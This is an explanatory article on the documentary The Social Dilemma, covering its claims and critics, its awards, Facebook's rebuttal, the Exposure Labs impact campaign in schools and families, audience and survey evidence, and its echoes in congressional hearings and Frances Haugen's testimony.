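# The Social Dilemma after its release: impact campaign, awards and influence on policy

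## The film, its Emmy awards and the dispute over its claims

*The Social Dilemma* is a 2020 American docudrama in which former technology insiders argue that social media companies have harmed their users and weakened democracy by building software to hold people's attention. Jeff Orlowski (now Orlowski-Yang) directed it and wrote it with Davis Coombe and Vickie Curtis. Larissa Rhodes produced it for Exposure Labs, the film and impact company that made Orlowski's earlier documentaries on melting glaciers and dying coral reefs. It premiered at the Sundance Film Festival on 26 January 2020. Netflix released it worldwide on 9 September 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and it reached tens of millions of homes within a month.

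The film stayed in use long after its release. Exposure Labs ran an impact campaign around it in schools, families and communities. An impact campaign is organised work around a film (screenings, teaching materials, partnerships, meetings with lawmakers) that aims to change behaviour or policy. The film presents the analysis of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit co-founded by Tristan Harris, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando, who all appear in it. People on several sides brought the film into debates about regulating platforms, and some of its supporters credit it with lawsuits and laws. Many attempts to sue platforms are hindered by Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields them from most liability for what their users post.

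### What the film argues

The argument starts with advertising. A platform that is free to use earns money by selling advertisers a share of its users' attention, so it gains when people stay longer and come back more often. It records what each person clicks on, watches and lingers over, and trains software on those records to predict which post, video or notification will keep that person clicking, reacting or watching. In this process, called engagement optimisation, the software shows the likeliest candidate and the user's response becomes new training data. Nobody involved has to intend any harm, but the software chooses items by whether they will hold someone's attention, regardless of whether they are true or good for that person. The interviewees attribute misinformation, political polarisation and teenage depression to this.

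Most of the people making this case on screen used to work for the companies. Harris was a designer at Google, Justin Rosenstein led the team that built Facebook's "like" button, and Tim Kendall was Facebook's director of monetisation. Outside critics also appear, including the Harvard scholar Shoshana Zuboff and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt.

A scripted story about a family of five runs between the interviews. The teenage son, Ben, promises his mother to go a week without his phone. Three characters in a control room, all played by Vincent Kartheiser, represent the software's goals of engagement, growth and advertising. They notice that Ben has stopped using his phone and lure him back with a notification about his ex-girlfriend's new relationship. They then feed him videos from a fictional extremist movement, the "Extreme Center", and police eventually detain him at one of its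 rallies. His younger sister, Isla, becomes depressed after strangers mock her appearance online.

### The Emmy record

*The Social Dilemma* received seven Emmy nominations and won two, according to the Television Academy's entry for the film. It won them on 12 September 2021, at one of the Creative Arts ceremonies that precede the main Primetime Emmy broadcast. SHOOTonline's *“Boys State,” “76 Days,” “Dick Johnson Is Dead,” “Secrets of the Whales”* (2021) lists the other winners from that afternoon's ceremony.

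| Category | Nominees for *The Social Dilemma* | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, nonfiction program | Vickie Curtis, Davis Coombe, Jeff Orlowski | *The Social Dilemma* |
| Picture editing, nonfiction program | Davis Coombe | *The Social Dilemma* |
| Directing, documentary/nonfiction program | Jeff Orlowski | Kirsten Johnson, *Dick Johnson Is Dead* |
| Documentary or nonfiction special | Larissa Rhodes, Daniel Wright, Stacey Piculell | *Boys State* |
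| Cinematography, nonfiction program | John Behrens, Jonathan Pope | Gavin Thurston, *David Attenborough: A Life on Our Planet* |
| Music composition, documentary (original dramatic score) | Mark Crawford | Steven Price, *David Attenborough: A Life on Our Planet* |
| Sound editing, nonfiction or reality program | Richard Gould, James Spencer, Andrea Gard | Jonathan Greber, Pascal Garneau, *The Bee Gees: How Can You Mend a Broken Heart* |

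Orlowski's only Emmy for the film is the writing award he shares with Curtis and Coombe. The film did not win for directing or for best documentary special, which is awarded for the film as a whole.

Television professionals vote on the Emmys, and SHOOTonline describes that weekend's ceremonies as honouring "artistic and technical achievement". The two wins are therefore good evidence that people in the industry admired the film's writing and editing, but not that its claims are accurate, because voters do not check a documentary's statistics or test its account of how a ranking system works. In *Celebrating Two Emmy Wins for The Social Dilemma!* (2021), the Center for Humane Technology hoped that the recognition would bring the film more viewers, and did not present the prizes as proof of the film's case.

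A few other honours did concern social effect. The Boulder International Film Festival named the film Best Social Impact Film in March 2020, six months before Netflix released it, so the prize can only have recognised its potential. In May 2021 Exposure Labs won a Webby, an award for internet work, in a branded-content category for politics and advocacy. The same month the Television Academy (2021) named the film one of seven programmes in its annual Honors, which are separate from the Emmys and recognise television that has used storytelling "to advance social change". This is the closest any of the prizes comes to a finding about influence, but it is an awards body's judgement of merit and is not based on any measurement of what viewers or lawmakers did differently.

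### The critics and the dramatised scenes

Reviews were mostly favourable, and the aggregator Rotten Tomatoes counts 85 per cent of 66 reviews as positive. But much of the criticism was of the script and editing, for which the film won its Emmys.

The family story drew the most scorn. In *Telling people to delete Facebook won’t fix the internet*, a review for The Verge, Adi Robertson granted that the film explains clearly how sites keep people scrolling, but thought the drama undercut the interviews. The interviewees insist that social media is an unprecedented threat, but Ben loses interest in girls and sport and falls in with a bad crowd, the same story earlier generations told about rock music and television. At The New Republic, Elizabeth Pankova wondered why anyone would hire an actor to play the algorithm when the film was already interviewing people who had built such algorithms.

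Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics Program at Santa Clara University, admired the interviews but made a more damaging criticism. The experts explain that software can do great harm without anyone intending it, and that it makes choices very differently from a human being. The film then cuts to three smirking men deciding to "nudge" a teenager. A viewer who remembers the men will have learned nearly the opposite of what the experts said. When an interviewer raised this objection with Harris, he replied that he was a subject of the film, not its director.

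Raicu also criticized the editing. An early montage shows the insiders falling silent when Orlowski asks them what the problem is, as though they had no answer, but the rest of the film shows that they had many. Harris has said that his line about "checkmate" for humanity, which became one of the film's best-known moments, came from a different part of his presentation, about deepfakes (convincing fake video and audio). This is minor compared with the film's larger argument, but it shows that well-regarded editing can be far from faithful reporting.

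John Naughton, the Guardian's technology columnist, was one of the few to defend the dramatised scenes, which he thought necessary. He compared the industry's users to lab rats and said its critics face the problem of "explaining to the rats what's happening to them" while the phones keep handing out treats. His argument has some merit. Raicu herself observes that many keen users do not know that an algorithm selects the posts they see, and a lecture on machine learning would hardly have reached them. Naughton's defence supports using some dramatic device, but it gives less support to the one Orlowski chose, which gives the software a human face and human malice.

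### One-sidedness and the evidence of harm

In his review for Slate, also published by Portside as *The Social Dilemma Fails to Tackle the Real Issues in Tech*, Pranav Malhotra objected that the film gives most of its time to repentant insiders and leaves out scholars such as Safiya Noble, Sarah T. Roberts and Siva Vaidhyanathan, who had long written about how platforms reflect and amplify inequality. He adds that Black women had warned about online abuse for years and that the film continues the neglect of their warnings. His criticism of the choice of speakers is a little too sweeping, since Zuboff and the legal scholar Rashida Richardson, both critics from outside the companies, do appear. Critics have a stronger case that the film includes too little dissent from its thesis. A Hoover Institution commentator found only one person on screen who challenges it, the University of Chicago economist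 Kevin Murphy, and identified him only by pausing the film to read his name card.

The film's one-sidedness matters most where it moves from correlation to cause. Haidt says that since about 2009, hospital admissions for self-harm among American girls had risen 62 per cent for those aged 15 to 19 and 189 per cent for those aged 10 to 14. The rise coincides with the spread of social media on phones, but timing alone cannot show that social media caused it, because other things also changed in those years. Malhotra cites the psychologist Sonia Livingstone, who points to economic inequality and climate change as other possible sources of young people's anxiety, and notes that research on social media and wellbeing is much more mixed than the film suggests.

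Robertson disputed the causal claim in a different way, citing cases in which the harm occurred without the supposed cause. False rumours on WhatsApp inspired lynchings in India, although WhatsApp is an encrypted messaging service with no algorithm choosing what people see. Several far-right killers emerged from small forums such as 8chan and Gab, which are not driven mainly by engagement software or profit. These cases show that engagement optimisation is not necessary for such harms, but Robertson acknowledges that it can still do harm, noting that the QAnon conspiracy theory began on small forums and then spread through Facebook's group recommendations.

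The film's claim that social media is addictive is also disputed. In the film the psychiatrist Anna Lembke calls social media a drug, and other speakers describe "likes" as delivering hits of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to reward. Jacobin's *No, Social Media Isn’t Destroying Civilization* (2020) dismisses this as discredited behaviourism and denies that people learn addiction through rewards at all. That denial goes too far, because learning from reward is a standard part of scientific accounts of addiction. In an interview for TheWrap's *Facebook Criticizes Netflix Doc ‘The Social Dilemma’ for ‘Distorted View’*, Orlowski made a narrower claim that is much easier to defend. He said the word addiction was not the point and that the apps "were designed to get us to come back". The film includes Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, admitting that the founders of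 such platforms knew they were exploiting a weakness in human psychology and went ahead.

Reviewers disagreed about what changes the film advocated, which bears on any later claim that it shaped policy. Pankova found no political message beyond a passing mention of "regulation", and thought the film at times resembled a commercial for the Center for Humane Technology. A writer for Scientific American thought the ending blamed capitalism. Raicu replied to Pankova that a call for regulation from so many Silicon Valley insiders is a substantial message in itself, and that the tips in the closing credits about switching off notifications are self-defence for the meantime. Raicu's reading is fairer, but a general call for regulation is far from a proposal that a legislator could put into a bill.

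### Facebook's rebuttal

Facebook responded at the start of October 2020, about three weeks after the Netflix release, with a seven-point document titled *What 'The Social Dilemma' Gets Wrong*. The company accused the film of burying the substance in "sensationalism" and of relying on people who had left the industry years before. The document covered addiction, advertising, algorithms, data, polarisation, elections and misinformation.

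On several of these points, Facebook answered a slightly different charge from the one in the film. For example, it said that it does not sell users' information, but the film's complaint is that companies use the information to predict and steer behaviour, which requires no sale. Facebook also said that its algorithms keep the service relevant, as those of Amazon, Uber and Netflix do. The gibe at Netflix was fair, and other critics made it too. Pixel Envy's *‘The Social Dilemma’ Dilemma* quotes the technology writer Mike Masnick on the million-dollar prize Netflix once offered for a better recommendation algorithm. But Netflix made its money from subscriptions in 2020, and the film's argument concerns companies that make theirs from advertising.

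Facebook's moderation figures have a similar weakness. The company reported that it had removed over 22 million pieces of hate speech in the second quarter of 2020, up from 9.6 million the quarter before, and had found more than 94 per cent of them before any user complained. It also had over 70 fact-checking partners. These figures are evidence of effort, but they do not measure how much hate speech stayed up, or how many people the ranking software showed it to before Facebook removed it. The company also said that the overwhelming majority of what people see on Facebook is not political. That could well be true, but the remainder could still do real damage.

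Facebook gave its most specific evidence under the heading of addiction. It said that its News Feed teams have no incentive to increase the time people spend on Facebook. As an example, it said that a 2018 change to the feed's ranking, which favoured "meaningful social interactions" and showed fewer viral videos, cut time on Facebook by 50 million hours a day.

The 50 million hours cannot measure the effect of the ranking change, because the drop came before it. Facebook (2018) first gave the figure in its results for the last quarter of 2017, which it published on 31 January 2018. In them, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg attributed the drop to changes the company had made "last quarter", including showing fewer viral videos. BBC's *Facebook users spending less time online* reported at the time that people were already spending less time on the site before Facebook announced its major News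 Feed changes in January. WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) treats the video changes as early parts of the same shift, which gives the company a partial defence, though the ranking change itself still came later.

The loss was only about 5 per cent of the total, or roughly two minutes a day for each of Facebook's 1.4 billion daily users, and the BBC reported that the company's results beat expectations that quarter. The loss still counts against the crudest version of the film's thesis, that Facebook would never give up any of its users' time. But time is only one measure of engagement. The 2018 system ranked posts by a score that gave weight to comments, reshares and reactions, so it still chose what to show people by how strongly they were likely to respond. What this rewarded became a central question in 2021, when the former Facebook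 product manager Frances Haugen took the company's internal research to the Senate.

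## The campaign in schools, families and communities

The closing credits of The Social Dilemma include a few tips for viewers, and Exposure Labs put the rest of its advice on the film's website. The site's *Take Action* page groups its suggestions under three headings: share the film, "reboot" your own use of social media, and "rebuild the system" by supporting new rules. Much of the material is written for groups that have just watched the film together, such as households or school classes.

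### The Virtual Tour and community screenings

Exposure Labs had promoted its film about melting glaciers through hundreds of community screenings, but in 2020 the pandemic ruled out large gatherings. For The Social Dilemma, the company ran a series of online discussions instead. The film's *Virtual Tour* page lists four of them. Orlowski and several interviewees from the film opened the series. In another event, the journalist Lisa Ling talked to Californian teenagers about isolation, and the remaining two covered election disinformation and digital rights.

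Anyone could host a screening of The Social Dilemma. According to the film's *FAQ*, this cost nothing beyond a Netflix subscription, but hosts had to register for one-time permission to show the film to a group. Registered hosts also received technical advice, promotional images, discussion questions and bonus interview clips three or four minutes long. Teachers got a password-protected link that students could use at home. For a week in spring 2021, every teacher and student in the United States could watch the film free for Financial Literacy Month, according to its classroom screening page. That week's lesson was about how marketers use psychology to prompt impulse buying.

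The 94-minute film is too long for most lessons, so Exposure Labs released a free 40-minute edition on 15 October 2021. This edition kept the control-room scenes that Irina Raicu thought misleading, but the lesson materials ask what the three characters in those scenes represent. A teacher could use that question to explain that no such men exist.

### What families discussed and did

Exposure Labs published its main text for groups, the Discussion & Action Guide, on The Social Dilemma's *Start a Conversation* page. The first half covers three "dilemmas" (mental health, democracy and discrimination), each with a few statistics and some questions. The second half has separate parts for families, students and teachers, technology workers, and advertisers.

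The family discussion in The Social Dilemma's *Discussion & Action Guide* starts from a scene in which the fictional family locks its phones in a kitchen container, a solution that does not last long. Family members then discuss whether using their own devices affects anyone's mood or relationships, whether anyone wants to use them less, whether the house should have rules, and what technology companies could do to protect children. Afterwards the family can write a media agreement, a set of house rules based on a template from the children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media. It can also use a kit from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, to make a child's accounts safer and more private. The guide directs anyone who is anxious, depressed or having suicidal thoughts to a therapist or a helpline. The Center for Humane Technology's *For Parents & Educators* page has draft letters that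 parents can send to a school principal or to other parents.

Some of the guide's statistics, like the film's figures on self-harm, are only correlations. In one, teenagers who use devices for at least three hours a day are 35 per cent more likely to have a suicide risk factor than those who use them for under an hour. The guide does not warn parents that this may be because unhappy teenagers spend more time on their phones.

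The other groups have tasks closer to their work or studies. Students ask what the algorithm shows them and whether it is useful or manipulative. Technology workers consider what other business models the platforms could have chosen, and can sign up for a course from the Center for Humane Technology. Exposure Labs asks advertisers to share the film with seven colleagues within ten days. It borrowed that target from early social media companies, which had found that connecting each new user with seven friends within ten days helped them grow very fast.

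In Baruch College's *Response to The Social Dilemma*, students from one class at the college, part of the City University of New York, answer questions from the guide as a writing exercise. Several describe phone rules at dinner, and one says the family began eating in separate rooms during the pandemic. Another doubts that their family would behave any differently without technology. Asked what companies should do, most suggest time limits, age checks or alerts to parents. Almost nobody mentions advertising or the business model, although these are the film's main subject. This is only one class, and its answers stayed close to the questions the teacher chose, which were mostly about facts, algorithms and family life.

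### Materials and grants for young people

The Social Dilemma's *Gen Z Action Guide* is for teenagers and students to use on their own. It begins with small investigations, such as keeping a diary of one day's social media use, comparing the news feeds of Democrats and Republicans, and running a favourite website through a tool that detects trackers. Another task is to upload a selfie to PimEyes, a face-recognition search engine, even though the campaign opposes the collection of personal data. The actions that follow range from changing personal habits to petitioning a school for a technology policy and urging elected representatives to regulate.

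The first suggested action is the Social Media Reboot, a seven-day pledge with tips from people in the film. By the end of 2021 it had helped 26,000 people "take back control" of their relationship with technology, according to Exposure Labs' *2021 Annual Report* (2021). The Social Dilemma's *Take a Social Media Reboot* page offers only testimonials as evidence, from people who felt calmer or got more done. People who gave up early are unlikely to have written one.

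Experiments on similar breaks suggest more modest benefits. For *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?*, researchers asked young people to cut either their overall smartphone use or only their social media use for a little over a week. Those who cut overall use reported small gains, including higher life satisfaction and less loneliness. Those who cut only social media gained less, and on some comparisons their emotions got worse. Neither group became less depressed. Longer-lasting change seems possible with stronger measures. In a field experiment reported in *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), paying people to use social media less reduced their use even after the payments stopped, and an app for setting time limits also cut use substantially. Neither study tested the Reboot, but they suggest that a week of tips would probably do little for depression and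 that a pledge may need to be backed by payments or a working time limit.

Exposure Labs also gave small grants with LookUp, a youth digital wellbeing organisation. Prompted by the film, LookUp's teenage leaders held an online Youth 4 Youth Summit on 24 October 2020. Thrive Global's *The Social Dilemma Calls for Action Gen Z Answers* advertised it as a gathering for young people who wanted to act. Two teams later received mentoring and $2,500 each. On Our Terms explained to young people what they agree to when they accept a platform's terms and conditions, and ASMBL was a nonprofit social network for activists. Maddie Freeman, a 19-year-old who had lost friends to suicide, applied for the same grant to expand "No Social Media November", a month-long challenge she had piloted at her high school. The annual report does not list her as one of the two winners, but Exposure Labs mentored her for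 a year. In 2022 Exposure Labs limited the award to young storytellers, which excluded start-ups like ASMBL.

### The classroom debate

Exposure Labs made the Classroom Debate Resource, the most developed of the school materials, with the Washington and Boston debate leagues and some of their young debaters. It is a lesson plan for students from middle school to college and ends with each student giving a two-minute speech on the question "Should we change how social media is regulated?"

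The class first watches the 40-minute edition or the full film, with five questions to consider. One is about a remark by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil that platforms have no better proxy for truth than a click. Students then spend 20 minutes reading about how to argue. They learn to build an argument from a claim (what the speaker thinks), a warrant (the reason or evidence for it) and an impact (why it matters). In the worked example, the claim is that the speaker should set a daily limit on social media apps. The warrant is that too much time on them has damaged the speaker's mental health, and the impact is that anxiety keeps the speaker from enjoying life. A second handout covers persuasion through credibility, logic and emotion.

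The last 20 minutes are for the debate. Students outline a speech with an introduction of 20 to 30 seconds, two arguments of 30 to 45 seconds each, and a conclusion of 15 to 20 seconds. They can use the second argument to answer an objection. They then speak in groups of four or five, with a minute or two of cross-examination after each speech. If a group of five used the full two minutes for questions, the speeches and questions would take all 20 minutes, leaving no time to write the outlines. The stated total of two to two and a half hours is accurate only for the version with the full film, since the version with the short edition adds up to 80 minutes.

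The lesson plan only partly covers the case against regulation. Students may oppose regulation, they have to answer questions, and one stated aim is to understand several viewpoints. But students who oppose it must explain how else society might protect its information, its democracy and people's wellbeing, so both sides start from the premise that social media is doing serious harm. The introduction calls the business model "exploitative" and asks students to advocate a solution to it. For background, students have the film, its website and a list of possible regulations. They get no reading on how regulation might restrict lawful speech or burden small competitors, or on how mixed the research on harm is. The plan also doesn't assign sides, so a whole class could argue for regulation unopposed. A teacher could fix most of this by adding two articles and assigning half the class to each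 side.

### From the public debate to the Newsweek contest

Students from the Washington and Boston leagues demonstrated the exercise in an online debate on 28 September 2021. The Social Dilemma's *Should We Change How Social Media Is Regulated?* page names the five judges:

- Rishi Bharwani of Accountable Tech, which campaigns for restrictions on large technology companies
- Jason Downs, chief deputy attorney general of the District of Columbia, whose office had taken on Facebook and Amazon
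- Ariel Fox Johnson of Common Sense Media
- Jeff Seibert, a former Twitter executive who appears in the film
- Nancy Cooper, global editor in chief of Newsweek, a partner in the project

Three of the five panellists worked for organisations pressing for stronger rules or enforcing existing ones, and none of the five represented the platforms or critics of regulation.

Newsweek (2021) announced a national contest on 29 November with Exposure Labs and the National Association for Urban Debate Leagues, whose 22 leagues had nearly 11,000 student debaters. Entrants had until 21 March 2022 to submit a two-minute video. Newsweek described the task as debating policy solutions to the harmful effects of social media's business model, "as exposed by the film". This wording left students less room to question the film's claims than the classroom question did. The prizes were $500 scholarships and an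 appearance on Newsweek's podcast The Debate, and Exposure Labs promised to pass selected videos to legislators.

The four finalists, Deona Julary, Frank Anstett, Grace Kapsimalis and Stephen Githaka, discussed their arguments on the podcast with its host, Celeste Headlee. Earlier episodes featured the semi-finalists Isha Goswami, Alexis Gardner and Ashley Ontiveros, as well as the group Teens for Press Freedom. The Social Dilemma's Debate Project page links to the top 14 videos but does not give the number of entries or any legislator's response. The contest gave a few students a national audience, but it is unknown whether it influenced any policy.

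### How many people the film and campaign reached

The most quoted audience figure for *The Social Dilemma* is 38 million households in its first 28 days on Netflix. The film's home page calls these households "viewers", although Netflix counted accounts rather than individuals. In January 2020 Netflix had begun counting every account that chose to watch a title for at least two minutes, as MediaPost's *Netflix Adds 8.8M Subscribers In Q4, Intros New Viewership Reporting Method* explains. Before that, an account had to play 70 per cent of a film, or of one episode of a series. Engadget's *Netflix changes how it counts viewing popularity, pumps up 'The Witcher'* (2020) quotes Netflix's estimate that the new measure gave figures about 35 per cent higher on average. If *The Social Dilemma* was typical, roughly 28 million households would have counted under the old rule. Several people may also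 have watched on one account, so the number of individual viewers could be higher or lower than 38 million.

In *Awareness in Action* (2025), the Center for Humane Technology said more than 100 million people in 190 countries had watched the film, but it did not explain how it arrived at the number of viewers. Netflix offered the film in more than 190 countries, so the country figure probably describes where people could watch it.

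Exposure Labs says it supported over 5,000 screenings in more than 130 countries. Educators made half of the requests. The company gives no attendance figures, so a class of 20 may count the same as a public meeting of 300. It also arranged with Netflix to put the full film on YouTube for a limited time, where it had 1.5 million views in two months.

Exposure Labs' public report on the film's impact, *Impact Highlights* (2021), covers September 2020 to January 2021 and gives considerable space to the growth of the Center for Humane Technology. The film helped the center find new audiences and funding, and the center's podcast became Apple's top technology podcast. The podcast's total of 4.6 million downloads may include some from before the film. The report presents the film's promotion of the center as a success, though Elizabeth Pankova had complained that the film resembled a commercial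 for it.

### Whether viewers changed

The main study of the film's viewers comes from the Norman Lear Center at the University of Southern California, which researches the effects of entertainment. Exposure Labs worked with the center for ten months and summarised the results in its own annual report. The researchers surveyed 3,881 people in the United States and used propensity score matching, which compares viewers with non-viewers whose estimated likelihood of watching the film, based on their characteristics, was about the same. *Going Viral*, the center's earlier study of the film *Contagion*, also used matched pairs and profiled viewers by demographics, media preferences and politics.

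Viewers of *The Social Dilemma* supported changes to design and regulation more than non-viewers did. They were also more likely to limit their smartphone use, discuss social media with others and take some civic action. Seventy-one per cent of viewers thought the film was very or extremely successful at creating a sense of urgency.

Matching makes this comparison much better than a simple poll of fans, but it can only account for the characteristics that researchers measure. People who already worried about their phones may have been more eager to watch, and they would also have been more likely to set limits without the film. The sample also looks unusual, because nine in ten viewers said they had taken at least one campaign action, such as attending an event, signing a petition or joining a volunteer group. That rate is hard to believe of ordinary Netflix subscribers, so either some of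 the actions were very easy or the survey reached many people already close to the campaign. Exposure Labs calls the study independent and says Netflix had no say in the method or analysis, but Exposure Labs itself was a partner in the work.

The summary mentions no later survey of the same people, and no published study appears to have measured lasting change in viewers' habits. Good intentions after a film can fade quickly. *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat* describes randomised trials of a different documentary. In one trial, 68 per cent of viewers intended to eat less meat straight afterwards, against 20 per cent of participants who had not seen the film. In another, designed to discourage people from giving the answers they thought researchers wanted, viewers reported eating about as much meat 12 days later as participants who had not seen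 the film. Digital Tattoo, a University of British Columbia project, describes something similar among viewers of *The Social Dilemma*. Many announced on Twitter that they would delete their accounts, then found social media hard to give up. This account is anecdotal, but it is a reason to be cautious about what viewers say they will do.

### Individual advice and missing critics

One complaint about the film, that it left individuals to solve a problem created by companies, carried over to the campaign. Barnet and Bossio (2020), in *Netflix's The Social Dilemma highlights the problem with social media*, thought the film explained the problem fairly accurately but fell short on what people should do about it. Exposure Labs replies in its FAQ that deleting an account will probably improve a person's life but "won't solve the systemic problem", which needs changes in design and regulation.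 The website supports this reply, since its Take Action page tracks a bill to ban surveillance advertising (ads targeted using personal data) and links to campaigns aimed at the platforms.

The family materials are harder to defend. Apart from the one question about companies, they deal only with the household's own behaviour. The guide also advises hosts not to villainise one source of the problem, because that would let everyone else "off the hook", and to concentrate on what the people in the room can do. This is sensible advice for keeping a discussion civil, but it moves attention away from the companies. In 2025 the Norman Lear Center, the campaign's own research partner, criticised news and entertainment for the same habit in its report "Off the Hook". According to USC Annenberg's summary, they treated social media's harms largely as a matter of personal responsibility and seldom blamed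 the companies' business practices.

Pranav Malhotra made the second complaint, that the film favoured repentant insiders over long-standing critics. A reviewer in The Psychologist, who had worked as an expert adviser for CBS, suspected that producers preferred "cool tech bros and gals" who gave short answers over long-winded professors. Exposure Labs defends the choice in its FAQ, saying it wanted the people who had helped create the problem to explain its causes. It adds that these insiders cannot be relied on to solve the problem, and promises that the campaign will "pass the mic" to activists, organisations and survivors.

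The campaign partly kept that promise. The Virtual Tour brought in academics and activists who are not in the film, and one of the guide's three main topics is discrimination, including how hate speech detection software wrongly flags posts by African Americans. But the people quoted in the guide's discussion questions are all from the film. The new speakers also reached far fewer people than the film did. The Center for Humane Technology's 16 online events after the release, including one on how algorithms reinforce inequity, drew a little over 4,000 people in total.

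## The film in Congress and Frances Haugen's testimony

The clearest reference to *The Social Dilemma* in Congress came on 17 November 2020, ten weeks after the Netflix release. At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, the Republican chairman, Lindsey Graham, asked Mark Zuckerberg and Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, whether they had seen the film. Zuckerberg said he was "familiar with it". Dorsey had not seen it. "I would encourage both of you to see it," Graham told them. The exchange lasts about 20 seconds in Rev's commercial transcript, *Mark Zuckerberg & Jack Dorsey Testimony Transcript Senate Tech Hearing November 17* (2020).

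### Graham's questions on addiction

Much of the hearing was about how the two companies moderated political speech. Both had limited the spread of a New York Post story about Hunter Biden shortly before the presidential election, and several Republicans called this censorship. Graham also discussed health in his opening statement, citing a study of more than 6,500 Americans aged 12 to 15. It found that those who used social media for over three hours a day might be at higher risk of mental health problems, though this is a correlation, like the film's figures on self-harm.

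Graham then listed features that he thought made the products addictive. Pulling down a feed to refresh it resembles playing a slot machine, the like button offers social approval, and "streaks" count the days on which two users have stayed in touch. Streaks are a feature of Snapchat, which neither witness ran. The film makes much the same case as Graham did, but Tristan Harris had been comparing phones to slot machines for years before it came out, so Graham could have got the idea elsewhere.

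Graham compared social media to tobacco, which Americans once thought harmless enough to send to soldiers in combat. As they learned how addictive it was, they changed their minds about what to tell the public. He was unsure whether social media needed the same treatment, saying "I don't know if we need to go there".

Graham asked Zuckerberg whether Facebook could be addictive. Zuckerberg said that the company did not design it that way and that the research was not conclusive. He added that, contrary to "a lot of the memes and misinformation out there", Facebook did not give its News Feed team a goal for how much time people spent on its products. Facebook had made the same point in its rebuttal of the film about six weeks earlier, and evidence about its time-spent goals later came out in court. Graham's next question was whether Zuckerberg had seen the film.

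Graham finished by asking whether both men supported changing Section 230, and both said yes. But his argument for changing the law was largely about moderation. He wanted companies to adopt open standards and to disclose who checked facts for them. Those changes would not have affected how software ranks posts, which is what the film criticizes. Graham said he hoped the committee would later ask more directly whether social media was addictive, but he was about to step down as chair. His recommendation of the film is good evidence that it had reached a powerful senator, but he did not connect it to any bill.

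### The film's interviewees as witnesses

Tim Kendall, Facebook's former director of monetisation, testified to a House subcommittee on 24 September 2020, 15 days after the film's release on Netflix. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Hearing on “Mainstreaming Extremism”* page lists him as chief executive of Moment, whose app helps people limit their screen time. That role gave him a commercial interest in the problem, in addition to his regrets about it.

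In his written statement, *Testimony of Tim Kendall*, Kendall says he had expected to balance the needs of users, advertisers and employees, but that "we sought to mine as much human attention as possible". He compares Facebook's features to cigarette additives. Status updates, photo tags and likes, he says, were like the sugar and menthol that let smokers hold smoke in their lungs for longer. Facebook's ability to show inflammatory posts to the right person at the right time was like the ammonia that speeds nicotine to the brain.

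Kendall was well placed to describe what Facebook intended its early features to do. But he had left about a decade earlier, and he gave no data for his claim that these features "laid the groundwork for a teenage mental health crisis". His comparison with tobacco explains his view but does not show that likes act on the brain as nicotine does. His statement does not mention the film.

Harris testified at a House hearing on 8 January 2020, 18 days before the film opened at Sundance, so the film cannot have created Congress's interest in him. Video Highlight's *Tristan Harris Congress Testimony* describes his appearance, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Americans at Risk* (2021) is the official record of the hearing.

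When Harris testified to a Senate subcommittee on 27 April 2021, the chairman, Chris Coons, introduced him as "the primary subject of the Netflix documentary, The Social Dilemma" (Rev, *Senate Hearing on Social Media Algorithms Full Transcript April 27*, 2021). Harris also mentioned the film in his opening remarks. Coons cited it only as one of Harris's credentials, so this is a weaker citation than Graham's.

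The senators paid more attention to the film's argument than to the film itself. Harris told them that people are worth more to the platforms when they are "addicted, outraged, polarized, narcissistic, and disinformed". Ben Sasse, the senior Republican, thought the companies' answers were incompatible with Harris's claim and asked their representatives what was wrong with it. Lauren Culbertson of Twitter replied that ranking can help people catch up quickly and log off. Monika Bickert of Facebook pointed to the "meaningful social interactions" change of 2018, which she said had cut time spent on Facebook by tens of millions of hours a day. Facebook had already used this defence against the film, despite the problem with its dates, and Bickert now repeated it under oath.

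Coons also asked whether employees' pay depended on engagement. Bickert said engineers had no incentive "simply to increase time on the site". Harris, who had worked at Google rather than Facebook, replied that, as he understood it, the measures that mattered were the number of sessions and the number of people active each week. Resolving the disagreement would have required Facebook's internal documents.

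### Haugen's decision to come forward

Frances Haugen brought such documents to a Senate Commerce subcommittee on 5 October 2021. She had been a product manager since 2006, at Google, Pinterest, Yelp and then Facebook, working mostly on ranking and recommendation software. In her written testimony, *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), she says she joined Facebook in 2019 because someone close to her had been radicalised online. She led product work on civic misinformation there and later worked on counter-espionage.

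Senator Brian Schatz asked Haugen when she decided to become a whistleblower. She described a long series of moments in which Facebook put profit before safety. She said she realised she needed outside help when the company dissolved its civic integrity team after the 2020 election.

She did not mention the film when explaining either decision. Its title does not appear in her written statement or in Rev's *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies on Children & Social Media Use* (2021), a transcript of the whole hearing. The transcript marks a few words as inaudible and does not include any written questions that senators sent afterwards. Her testimony therefore gives no reason to think that the film prompted her to act.

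A documented link between Haugen and the film dates from after her testimony. The University of California, Los Angeles, chose the film as the main subject of its Common Experience programme for 2021–22. In September 2022 the student newspaper, the Daily Bruin, published a joint video interview with Haugen and Orlowski-Yang, introduced in *Demystifying the Dilemma* (Busenberg and Beymer, 2022). The interview shows that the two were willing to make their case together, but it came too late to explain why Haugen leaked the documents.

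### How "meaningful social interactions" worked

Haugen mainly criticised what she called engagement-based ranking, which the film's interviewees also describe. She said Facebook knew that posts that provoke an extreme reaction are more likely to get a click, a comment or a reshare, so software that ranks posts by those responses will tend to favour such posts. From 2018 the company measured the responses as meaningful social interactions, or MSI.

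Suppose that, under this kind of measure, a like is worth 1 point and a comment or reshare is worth 10. The software multiplies each value by the chance that a particular user will respond in that way, and adds up the results. These point values are invented, and Facebook's real system used many more signals.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a reshare | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
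| Friend's holiday photo | 30% | 2% | 1% | 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6 |
| Angry political post | 10% | 8% | 6% | 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.5 |

The political post ranks first, although the user is three times as likely to like the photo. The post would get the same score whether the comments were thoughtful or abusive. Haugen criticised Facebook's real measure for this, saying it counted bullying and hate speech in the comments as meaningful. She also said that publishers changed their behaviour to suit the measure. BuzzFeed told Facebook that its most successful posts on the platform included some of the ones it was most ashamed of.

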